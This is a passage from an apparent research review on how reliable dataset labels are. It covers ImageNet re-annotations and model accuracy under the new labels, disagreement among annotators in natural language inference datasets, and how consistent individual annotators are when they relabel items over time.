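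In the published version, 31,448 images have one label, 16,666 (33.3%) have several, and 1,886 (3.8%) show none of the 1,000 classes. In another 4,150 images (8.3%), the new labels do not include the original one. Volkov and colleagues count the original labels in these last two groups, roughly 12% of the total, as wrong. Some of these errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier", but others took research to find. The team learned that a photograph labeled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, an almost identical snake, after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

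The 12% also depends on how the team handled class names that did not fit their photographs: they preferred to change the name instead of rejecting the images. One class is officially "ear", as in an ear of grain, but nearly all of its photographs show corn. The annotators would have counted more errors if they had held every photograph to WordNet's wording.

### Why the share of images with several labels varies

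Volkov and colleagues compare their 33.3% with rates of 11.0% to 21.6% from four earlier projects. The table gives those rates and the number of images each is based on. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Re-annotation | Images behind the figures | Several labels | Original label absent from the new ones | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 that a model had flagged | 11.0% | About 26% | About 16% |
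| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000, half of them checked by people | 14.9% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 chosen at random | 21.6% | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% | 8.3% | 3.8% |

The lowest rate, 11.0%, isn't comparable with the others because Northcutt and colleagues, who put ImageNet's error rate at about 6%, had workers check only the images that their method flagged as suspicious. The workers found a second valid label on 597 of those 5,440 images, or 1.2% of the validation set. Their expert review gives a better estimate. The experts found a second valid label on 122 of 934 flagged images and 91 of 1,000 unflagged ones, which implies a rate of about 9.5% for the whole set. This is still an underestimate, because the review compared the original label with only one alternative, and a photograph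 can show objects from many other classes.

Beyer and colleagues' rate is low for a different reason. They divided by all 50,000 images, but people reviewed only half of them. About 29% of the reviewed images had several labels. The other half were counted as having one label because six models agreed on it, though a photograph with an obvious main object can also show others.

ReImageNet's multi-label rate is high partly because of its rules. Volkov and colleagues attribute it to their original instruction to label everything visible. They later dropped that instruction, so some labels for small objects may disappear as annotators go over the images again. The team also added broader classes automatically, so an image of an agaric is also labeled as a mushroom. In 912 of the 16,666 images with several labels, all the labels apply to the same box.

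*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports an even higher rate. After relabelling, 47.9% of the 10,000 images in ImageNetV2 had two or more labels. That dataset was built by imitating ImageNet's procedure, but the imitation introduced a statistical bias, so the two differ somewhat. Two annotators labelled each image while seeing 20 labels suggested by a model. Both chose exactly the same labels, including the original, for only 3,575 images. Five more experienced annotators then revised the labels of the other 6,425, with the earlier choices already ticked. An earlier study of 1,000 ImageNetV2 images had put the rate at 34.4%.

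The share of images that lost their original label varies even more, from 2.3% to 14.8%, probably in part because the annotators' expertise differed. Tsipras and colleagues gave each object the label that most of their untrained workers chose, so a correct but obscure dog breed could lose to a familiar one. The object their workers chose as the main one matched the original label on only about 80% of images. Shankar and colleagues' trained panel kept the original label far more often.

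### Corrections that contradict each other

Kisel and colleagues combined the corrections from the four earlier projects in the table. In the full validation set, 57.2% of images had labels from at least two projects, and 33% had labels from at least two projects that all matched. The projects therefore agreed on about 58% of the images they had in common and disagreed on the other 42%.

The projects left the original label unchanged on nearly 94% of the images they labeled identically. They agreed on something else, such as a particular correction or set of labels, on only the other 6%, or about 2% of the validation set. By contrast, each project that drew on the whole set, and not just on suspicious images, had removed or replaced the original label on between 5% and 18% of its images.

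The 57.2% seems to come from counting every image as reviewed by Beyer and colleagues, since the other three projects covered 40%, 20% and 11% of the set and would together cover about 57% if they overlapped at random. If so, some of the agreement is between people and an automatic rule. Kisel and colleagues also accepted a verdict from Northcutt and colleagues' workers only if all five agreed, while the original study required three, which may have made the projects look less consistent than they were.

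Much of the remaining conflict comes from how classes are defined. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel the validation images of the weasel, the mink, the polecat and the black-footed ferret. The expert confirmed 44% of the weasel labels, 68% of the mink labels and 32% of the polecat labels. Of the 50 images labeled "black-footed ferret", one showed that species and 40 showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. Vasudevan and colleagues, however, had merged all four classes because they overlap, so they would not count a polecat labeled "weasel" as a mistake. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, a 2026 study by several of the researchers behind the expert relabeling, kept the classes separate but renamed the last one "domestic ferret". Under the new name, the 40 images of domestic ferrets are labeled correctly and the one image of a black-footed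 ferret is not.

Each of these decisions is reasonable, and the people who made them could agree on which animal is in every photograph. Even so, 41 of 50 verdicts would change after the renaming, so anyone who stores verdicts should also store the definitions used to reach them.

### Which models gain from the new labels

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against both sets of labels, using the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. All ten scored higher against the new labels, but the gains varied widely.

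| Model | Main training | Original labels | New labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose, text and images | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Images paired with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet's labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 |
| EVA-02 | Fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

EVA-02's last stage of training used ImageNet's training set, whose labels came from the same procedure as the original validation labels, so the model repeats many of the validation labels' mistakes. Its accuracy figures give a minimum for how many. EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,940 images. The new labels count its answer as right on 42,570 of the images whose original label the annotators kept, so at most that many of the matches can be on those images. In the other 1,370 or more matches, it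 gave a label that the annotators had rejected. That is at least about a third of the 4,150 images with a rejected label.

GPT-5.4 did better than EVA-02 on those 4,150 images. Where the annotators settled on a single different label, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. EVA-02 remains well ahead overall, but its lead is 13.7 points, down from 18.8 with the original labels.

Part of every gain comes from more generous scoring. Under the new labels, a model is right if it names any accepted object, so its score can't fall on an image that kept its original label and gained others. GPT-5.4 got about 2,450 more images right than before. It was right on only about 1,830 of the images whose original label the annotators had rejected, so at least 620 of the additional correct answers, or a quarter, come from accepting more labels. The true share could be much larger. Volkov and colleagues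 warn that this makes the new accuracies not comparable with the single-label figures of the past decade. More accepted labels don't make an image easy, though, because busy scenes are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on images with two labels and 79.0% on those with six or more.

Both effects would also occur in a check that compares an AI overseer's verdicts with stored ones. An overseer trained on the stored verdicts would reproduce them, including the mistakes, and appear perfectly steady. One trained differently would appear to have drifted, even on items where it was right and the stored verdict was wrong. If the auditors began to accept several verdicts per item, both overseers would score higher without having changed.

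### When annotators see a model's answer

The study that renamed the ferrets also tested how far annotators would revise their own corrections. The annotators looked again at the 2,972 images, from 625 classes, for which their new labels did not include the original one. Each image came with four unattributed answers in random order: the original label, the annotators' own first correction, and the answers of two models, GPT-4o and SigLIP 2.

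GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the annotators' correction on about half of these images. On review, the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or together with their own, for 52.6% of the images in that half to which they had first given one label and 49.5% of those to which they had given several. They therefore adopted GPT-4o's answer on about a quarter of all the reviewed images.

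"Accepted" answers include both replacements and additions. On disputed images with a single label, annotators replaced their correction with GPT-4o's answer about 34% of the time and added the answer to their own about 18% of the time. In about 16% of cases, they abandoned both in favor of something else. They therefore gave up their first correction completely on half of these images, even though they were trained and had already looked at the image once with model suggestions on the screen. On images with several labels, they mostly kept their list and added GPT-4o's answer to it.

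It's hard to say how much of this is improvement. The annotators did not know which answer came from a model, and they stood by their own correction in 31% of the single-label disputes and 47.5% of the others, so they were not always deferring. But seeing a plausible label can also persuade someone who would never have thought of it, which may be why Riley and colleagues' translators kept some false error marks. The case study had no comparison group that looked at the images again without suggestions, so it can't separate the mistakes that GPT-4o helped people notice from the labels they accepted because GPT-4o suggested them.

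This matters for ReImageNet because the annotators now reviewing its images see suggestions from multimodal models, the kind of model that gains most from the new labels. These suggestions could inflate the gain but are unlikely to explain all of it. In the study of 625 classes, annotators made the new labels with suggestions from another model, before they saw any of GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o's accuracy still rose by 6.0 points while EVA-02's fell by 0.1. Part of GPT-4o's gain comes from the study counting every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid class, but EVA-02 was scored the same way and did not gain.

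## Disagreement between people in natural language inference

People disagree about how to label many sentence pairs in natural language inference, even short and simple ones. They do so even though the definitions of entailment, contradiction and neutral exclude one another, which should prevent the problems that divided ImageNet's annotators.

Researchers long treated disagreement between annotators as noise that a majority vote would remove. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for the part that isn't noise. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates variation from error by the reason for a label. Differing labels count as variation if annotators have valid reasons for them, and a label is an error if the reason is invalid, as when the annotator misunderstood the instructions or selected the wrong option by accident.

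If a pair has one right answer and people occasionally slip, more votes should make that answer clearer, whereas more votes on a pair with two defensible readings should only give a more precise estimate of the split. Researchers have tested this by collecting many more labels than the datasets' creators did.

### Fifty ratings per sentence pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, drew 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair. Workers moved a slider from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) through 0 (it may or may not be true) to 50 (it is definitely true) instead of choosing a label. The researchers dropped workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's or who rated too few pairs, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings. They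 also rescaled each worker's ratings, because some people use more of a slider than others.

They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise, the ratings of a pair would form one bell curve around the true answer, wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. For each pair, they held out ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several if the ratings clustered in several places. The second model rarely predicted the held-out ratings worse than the first, and on many pairs it predicted them better, so the additional clusters were not accidents of who was in the sample.

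For 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed two groups, with the smaller one holding more than a fifth of the weight. For example, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is always forceful and whether something a person confesses must be true. The ratings for most of the other pairs formed a single group, so one number summarized each pair adequately.

The experiment makes careless clicking an unlikely explanation for the split pairs, but it can't distinguish a shared misreading from a reasonable alternative reading. If a quarter of workers misread a sentence in the same way, they would also form a second group that new raters reproduce.

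Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences leave out too much context. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made hypotheses by replacing one word with a related one. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the paragraph around the premise. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Given only the words, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. Given a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that it ruled out picnicking.

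Longer texts also take more effort to read, which could increase the variance even if people's interpretations don't really differ. The researchers therefore measured how much the model with several groups improved the predictions. The improvement roughly doubled from words to sentences (0.11 to 0.21) but was almost the same for paragraphs (0.22). More context did not reduce disagreement in either measure, but there is only weak evidence that whole paragraphs create additional interpretations.

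To compare the ratings with the original labels, the researchers divided the slider into three equal parts and took the most common answer for each pair. This answer matched the original label on 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MNLI pairs. The pairs came from the training sets, where most labels record only what one writer intended, and the slider also changed the question people were answering. With 100 pairs per dataset, each figure could be off by eight or nine points.

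### A hundred new labels for the closest votes

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 new votes per pair, using the original three labels. They chose hard cases, taking only pairs from the SNLI and MNLI development sets whose majority label had just three of the five original votes. This gave them 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI.

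The researchers wanted to preserve disagreement, so they could not use majority voting to check quality. They tested applicants on pairs where more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had agreed, and about 40% failed. They then mixed more of these pairs into the real work and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%.

The new majority differed from the old one on 24.97% of the chosen SNLI pairs and 31.77% of the chosen MNLI pairs, all of which had close original votes. These changes affect 3.78% and 5.08% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in each development set. The smaller figures are minimums because they count every pair that was not voted on again as unchanged.

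In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that a woman is listening to music. Three of the five original votes were for entailment and two were for neutral, but 93 of the 100 new votes were for neutral and seven were for entailment. The majority moved in the opposite direction on an MNLI pair, in which the premise describes a man cocking a pair of pistols and the hypothesis is that he is preparing to fire them. Three of the five original votes were for neutral, but 94 of the 100 new votes were for entailment. A stricter standard for what counts as implied would therefore not explain both changes.

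### Why close votes often flip

Results like these don't require anyone to change their mind. Suppose a pair has only two plausible labels, and a share $p$ of all workers, more than half, would choose the more popular one. Five workers chosen at random can split 3 to 2 in either direction:

- Three votes for the more popular label have probability $10\,p^3(1-p)^2$.
- Three votes for the less popular label have probability $10\,p^2(1-p)^3$.

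The 10 counts the possible orders of the votes. Given that the vote was 3 to 2, the chance that it points the wrong way is the second probability divided by the sum of the two:

$$\frac{10\,p^2(1-p)^3}{10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 10\,p^2(1-p)^3} = \frac{1-p}{p+(1-p)} = 1-p$$

If 75% of workers favor one label for a sentence pair, a quarter of 3-to-2 votes on such pairs will name the other label. A new panel of 100 will almost always find the 75% majority, so about 25% of the labels will appear to change, which is the rate Nie and colleagues found for SNLI. When the split among workers differs between pairs, the expected rate is the average share of workers who prefer the less popular label, so an average of about 32% would produce the MNLI figure.

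For a 4-to-1 vote, the same calculation uses the third powers of $p$ and $1-p$, and for a unanimous vote it uses their fifth powers. The table gives the chance that the original majority was wrong.

| Original vote | 60% favor the popular label | 75% favor it | 90% favor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 4 to 1 | 23% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5 to 0 | 12% | 0.4% | below 0.01% |

Choosing the items with the closest votes selects the labels most likely to flip. Chance differences between panels also affect baselines built from a small panel's verdicts. If two panels of five vote on pairs that split people 75–25, their majorities will differ on about 19% of the pairs, even if everyone's views stay the same.

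The calculation leaves out the fact that inference has three labels and that some of the chosen pairs had a 3–1–1 vote. If 75% of people favor one label and the rest divide evenly between the other two, the majority label in a 3–1–1 vote is wrong only about 5% of the time. The calculation also assumes that all five votes are random draws from the same population as the later 100, but one of the five came from the person who wrote the hypothesis to fit a label.

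The headphones pair shows how much the writer's vote can matter. If 7% of workers favor entailment, five random voters would produce a 3-to-2 majority for it about 0.3% of the time. If the writer intended an entailment, one vote already favors it and only two of the four validators need to agree, which happens about 2.5% of the time, or eight times as often.

Finally, some of the label changes may reflect differences in how the labels were collected. SNLI relied on about 30 trusted validators, while more than 1,600 workers labeled the SNLI part of ChaosNLI under new instructions. Nie and colleagues partly separated these effects from other causes by having another 100 workers, none of them from the first ChaosNLI panel, label 200 of the pairs from each set under the new procedure. The second panel's majority matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, but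 it matched the original label, chosen by five people, on only 77.5% and 66%. Even with 100 votes each and the same instructions, the two large panels chose different majority labels for one MNLI pair in seven.

The hidden test pairs also help to interpret small minorities of votes. Experienced workers got about 92% of those easy pairs right, so roughly 8% of their answers were slips. The seven votes for entailment on the headphones pair are about what slips would produce, so that pair may well have one right answer, which the original vote missed. Slips cannot explain the votes on another SNLI pair, in which a person glides with a huge parachute and the hypothesis says the person is falling to safety with it. The 100 votes split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. A baseline that stores only the majority label would not record this difference between the two pairs.

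### Annotators judge their own reasons

Vote counts don't show whether a minority answer is a mistake, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators to explain their labels. They drew 500 items at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Four annotators (the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics) each labeled all 500. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs.

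At least a month later, the same four people saw every label-reason pair for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether the reason made sense for the label. They upheld 88.57% of the pairs they had written themselves. For 82.82% of the pairs, at least two of the writer's three colleagues upheld the pair. People upheld their own pairs most often when the label was neutral (94%), compared with 84% for entailment and 82% for contradiction.

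Weber-Genzel and colleagues count an item's label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still stand by their reasons. Some of these errors are obvious, as when one annotator labeled an item about Jesuits in Asia as entailment because both sentences supposedly suggested "that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions such a speaker, so the reason probably belonged to a different item. All four judges rejected it.

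By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors of their own in 188 of the 500 items. That number must include every item with at least one withdrawn label-reason pair, because 129 erroneous labels can't cover 188 items. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) later found that 117 of the 333 items with several labels had at least one label that everyone who had given it withdrew. The number of items with an erroneous label is therefore between 117 and 129, or about a quarter of the 500.

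The method treats an annotator's later judgment as the correct one, which is questionable in some cases. In one example, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator first called this a contradiction because the premise gives a price in cents, and later rejected that reason. The label counts as an error because the annotator changed their mind, even though two of the three colleagues still accepted the reason. Conversely, a mistake counts as valid variation if the annotator repeats it a month later.

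In the second round, annotators judged reasons from the first round instead of labelling the items again. They also saw their colleagues' reasons, which may have persuaded them. The 88.57% is therefore not self-agreement in the usual sense, which other researchers have measured for entailment by having annotators repeat the task after two weeks.

An experiment with language models suggests that seeing alternative reasons can by itself change how a reason is judged. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four open models from 2024 write reasons for each label and then score them from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave its reasons an average score of 0.80 when it scored them one at a time, but 0.50 when it saw all its reasons for an item together. For the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, the average fell from 0.83 to 0.73. No time had passed and no opinion had developed between the two scorings. People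 may respond differently, but the VariErr design cannot test this because it has no group that judged its old reasons without seeing the other reasons.

Withdrawing labels increased agreement but did not eliminate disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that allows several labels per item, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators withdrew some of their own labels, and to 0.69 when only labels upheld by colleagues were kept. Some of the second rise is automatic, because removing labels that others reject leaves labels that others accept. After annotators withdrew their own labels, items still had 1.50 labels on average, down from 1.76.

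Annotators often stood by labels that few other people chose. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen each one. Annotators had withdrawn 35 of the 100 least popular. Ranking the labels by how many of the other annotators approved them in the second round identified withdrawn labels better, with 47 in the bottom 100. Under either ranking, discarding the bottom 100 as errors would remove more labels that their annotators still defended than labels they had withdrawn.

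### What explains the variation

Some disagreement comes from gaps in the instructions. ChaosNLI's instructions, unlike SNLI's, left each worker to decide whether both sentences described the same scene. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) checked 500 random ChaosNLI pairs from SNLI and 500 from MNLI. They judged it unclear whether the two sentences referred to the same situation in about 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MNLI pairs.

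Even a unanimous label can depend on whether annotators assume the two sentences describe the same event. All five original SNLI annotators labeled a race car starting up in front of a crowd and a man driving down a lonely road a contradiction, but the correct label is neutral if the sentences describe different events.

In ChaosNLI, neutral was the majority label more often on the unclear pairs than on the clear ones, as this explanation predicts. The researchers also calculated how votes for different labels varied together, but those figures fit their explanation less well. By their reading of the measure, people confused contradiction with neutral more often when the scene was clear. How much of the disagreement comes from this ambiguity therefore remains uncertain.

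Choi tested whether the logical structure of the sentences explains disagreement between annotators. Words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only" change which conclusions follow from a sentence, and people might lose track of them. Choi used a program to find these words in all 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. Annotators disagreed slightly more about hypotheses that contained them, but the type of logical structure explained only 3% to 4% of the differences in disagreement between pairs. A model with 20 such features explained 5%. Pairs with and without these words had similar shares of withdrawn labels and similar kinds of reasons. ChaosNLI includes only pairs whose original votes were close, so the effect could be larger in a full dataset.

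Differences between people explain more, at least in VariErr. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, estimated how much the chance of an error depends on the item and how much on the annotator. They applied a model of this form to two definitions of error:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \alpha + u_i + v_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that annotator $i$ makes an error on item $j$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the typical rate, $u_i$ is higher for annotators who err more often, and $v_j$ is higher for items with more errors. An error is a label that differs from the consensus under the first definition, and a label that its author later rejects under the second. The model for the first definition also had a term for the occasion, which had a smaller effect than the item or the annotator.

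The table converts their estimates into error rates. Each range runs from one standard deviation below the typical annotator or item to one above.

| Definition of error | Typical rate | Range between annotators | Range between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the consensus | 18% | 14% to 23% | 10% to 32% |
| Author later rejects the label | 7% | 2% to 21% | 7% to 8% |

Whether a label departs from the consensus depends mostly on the item, but people's decisions to withdraw their own labels depend almost entirely on who they are. Chew and colleagues also found that judges differed widely in how readily they accepted reasons, and that it mattered little who had written the reasons. The people who withdrew the most labels may have been the strictest judges. If so, VariErr's error rate partly reflects how strict its four annotators were, and four others could have produced a quite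 different rate.

Four people are too few to estimate how much annotators vary in general, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge other limits. For example, certain annotators consistently accepted one another's reasons, which could mean that they share an interpretation, but also that they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons annotators gave for their labels in VariErr into eight types and found that annotators had consistent personal habits. One chose neutral for nearly 60% of their labels and another for 44%. Their reasons varied too, with one annotator relying on background knowledge and inference for 30% of their reasons, compared with 14% for another, who mostly pointed out what the premise did not mention.

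Hong and colleagues also found that people can reason alike and still choose different labels. In one case, two annotators both noted that the premise didn't mention something, but one labeled the hypothesis neutral and the other labeled it a contradiction. They agreed about the sentences but applied the labels differently, and clearer label definitions might fix that.

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) groups the causes of disagreement into ambiguity in the sentences, unclear guidelines, and differences in the annotators' knowledge and behavior. It recommends that inference datasets record the coexisting readings instead of trying to settle on one. That makes sense for the parachute pair, but in the case that Hong and colleagues describe, recording both labels would present confusion about the task as a difference in interpretation.

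### How much of the disagreement is error

The evidence that much apparent variation is error is strongest in datasets where logic determines the answer. In FOLIO, the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* corrected 8.4% of FOLIO's inference labels and used an automatic theorem prover to confirm that the new labels agreed with the corrected logical formulas. Two people who disagree about such an item can't both be right unless they make different assumptions about background knowledge.

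Corrections are less stable when they depend on judgment. *MonaLog* (2019) describes an expert review of about 3,000 problems from SICK, an older inference dataset, that changed 409 labels, or 14%. *MonaLog*'s own corrections matched the earlier reviewers' labels on only 246 problems. The original labels evidently had many mistakes, but the experts did not agree on the right labels.

Careless work also creates disagreement, and it can leave a recognizable pattern. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labeled political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, they confused negative with neutral more than any other pair of labels. The researchers treat this steady confusion as real ambiguity, because political remarks in Setswana often criticize indirectly. In the later batches, agreement fell because annotators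 began to confuse all the labels more often. The researchers attribute this drop to people labeling mechanically and working at different times.

When annotators or researchers sort disagreements by cause, error usually accounts for a minority. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements and attributed between 2% and 21% of them to error, depending on the question. Many of the others were not real disagreements, because the annotators had chosen different answers that they all considered correct. Like VariErr, this method relies on people to recognize their own mistakes.

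Similar figures exist for the judgments that developers use to train AI models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI answers. The annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. Many large preference datasets store only one annotator's verdict or one consensus verdict per example, so nobody can tell from the labels which verdicts another person would have disputed.

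## Inconsistency of one person over time

A dataset that stores one label per example also doesn't show whether the same annotator would give that label again. Researchers measure this with self-agreement, which can be high even when agreement between people is low. For example, a strict reader and a lenient one will often disagree about what counts as hate speech, even if neither ever changes an answer.

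Researchers who work on language data rarely report self-agreement. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the field's main archive in September 2022 and found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers did (less than 0.07%), though many of the others collected no labels. In most of the 56, annotators saw the repeated items in the same session as the originals, when they might remember their answers. Two of the papers varied the interval, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, annotators became less consistent as the interval grew.

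### What the two measures might show together

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that self-agreement and between-person agreement can together indicate why labels vary.

| | Different people mostly disagree | Different people mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Each person is consistent** | Subjective item: people hold different but stable views | Straightforward item and good labels |
| **Each person is inconsistent** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work | Systematic errors, or a change of values across the whole group |

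They expected few items in the bottom right cell, where annotators agree with one another but not with their own earlier labels. Inconsistent people should match one another only by chance, unless they all make the same mistake or an event such as the #MeToo movement changes the views of a whole population. But this cell matters most for anyone auditing overseers. If a whole panel's standards move in the same direction, its members will still agree with one another, and auditors can detect the change only by comparing the panel's verdicts with its earlier ones.

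### Contested items, two weeks apart

To try out the table, Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed strongly. The tasks were to decide whether a post is offensive, whether a text is positive, negative or objective, how two MNLI sentences relate, and whether an expression such as "it" refers to anything (part of anaphora resolution). Of the 30 US crowd workers who started, 16 finished both rounds, which were two weeks apart. These workers labeled the items from scratch, whereas VariErr's annotators judged their old reasons.

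| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The workers changed about a quarter of their answers. A few careless people can't explain this, because everyone's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%.

The two columns are also surprisingly close. Two answers differed 25.8% of the time when they came from the same person and 33.3% when they came from different people. If people had no lasting view of an item and decided afresh each time, the columns would be equal. On these items, then, much of the apparent disagreement between people may be each person's own wavering. One vote per person isn't enough to separate this wavering from lasting disagreement. The 50–50 split on the parachute pair in ChaosNLI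 could come from two camps of 50 people who would never change their answers, or from 100 people who could each go either way.

Choosing contested items lowers self-agreement, because people rarely change their answer to an easy question. If a quarter of a dataset's items were as contested as these, and people repeated 98% of their answers on the rest, self-agreement on the whole dataset would be about 92%. Choosing contested items also makes comparing tasks risky, since the anaphora items may have been less contested than the sentiment items.

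The kappas are much lower than the percentages, at 0.23 for self-agreement and 0.04 for agreement between people. Abercrombie and colleagues averaged them across items, so they are not comparable with kappas calculated over a whole dataset. When nearly everyone gives an item the same label, one or two changed answers can bring its kappa down to about zero.

The experiment did not confirm the causes given in the table. Two researchers sorted the items that had produced disagreement or inconsistency into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, settling differences with a third. If the table were right, these groups would have had different combinations of self-agreement and between-person agreement, but the differences were small and not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Before discussion, the two researchers' kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment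 and 0.02 for anaphora. The table may be wrong, or the sorting may have been too unreliable to test it. Either way, low self-agreement on an item is evidence that the answers are unstable, but it does not identify the reason.

### Individuals waver more than their majority

The choice of contested items isn't the only reason for figures like 74%. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran got almost the same result in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023) with 96 texts they had not selected for disagreement. They asked German speakers fluent in English whether each text was hateful, and asked again two to eight weeks later. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, the researchers kept the 22 who had correctly labeled every clear-cut example of hate speech hidden among the items.

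When 22 people relabeled texts they had labeled before, they gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The texts were contested, since two different people agreed on only 64.2% of them. Self-agreement did not seem to fall further after the first two weeks, though there were few data points for longer intervals.

Half of the repeated texts appeared in the other language the second time. People tend to find swear words weaker in a second language, so the researchers expected annotators to be less consistent on these texts. Self-agreement was slightly higher instead, at 76.9% compared with 72.3% for texts that stayed in the same language.

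Self-agreement varied far more between individuals than in the other experiment, from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest figure is hard to explain by inattention, because random answers to a yes-or-no question would match a person's earlier answers about half the time, and this person also passed every hidden check. The person may have changed standards, calling almost everything hateful in one round and little beyond the obvious examples in the other. Without this person, the average would be about 77%.

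The panel's majority label was more stable than its members' individual labels, staying the same on 88.4% of the texts (kappa 0.77). Individual changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the majority label changes mainly where the vote was close.

This makes a panel's majority a better baseline than one person's verdict, but it also hides changes in individual votes. If eight of the 20 people who voted "hateful" on a panel of 22 changed their votes, the remaining 12 would still be a majority. A stable majority may also be specific to the panel. This panel's majority matched the dataset's original labels on only 71.7% of texts, so replacing the panel could change more verdicts than waiting two weeks did.

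### Where repeated verdicts held

Some annotators are much more consistent. For *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), eight gender studies students labeled messages that people had sent to chatbots. When the students judged messages again, their self-agreement on whether a message was abusive had a kappa of 0.89. About a fifth of all labels in the dataset were "abusive", so if the repeated messages were typical, about 96% of the answers stayed the same.

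Abercrombie and colleagues point out that these annotators were experts and worked under closer supervision than crowd workers. The students had labeled three practice batches of 100 messages, and after each one the researchers discussed examples with them and revised the instructions. But the task was probably also easier. The messages averaged only five to seven words, the students could see the preceding conversation, and only 16% of the abuse was implicit. Nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the items.

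The students were less consistent when judging whether abuse was explicit or implicit. Self-agreement was moderate, while agreement between students was low, with an alpha of 0.26. Each student had a fairly steady idea of what counts as implicit, but their ideas differed, which matches the table's pattern for subjective items.

An annotator can label an item consistently and still be wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree with one another while all misinterpreting a concept in the same way. Likewise, a person who misreads the instructions the same way on two occasions can have perfect self-agreement.

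Whether verdicts are judged stable can also depend on how researchers count them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people used a five-point scale to rate how similar pairs of AI-written answers were. They rated overall similarity first, then similarity in meaning and form a day later. In each round, each person saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items after the first, with the two answers in reversed order, which made 24 repeats for each question.

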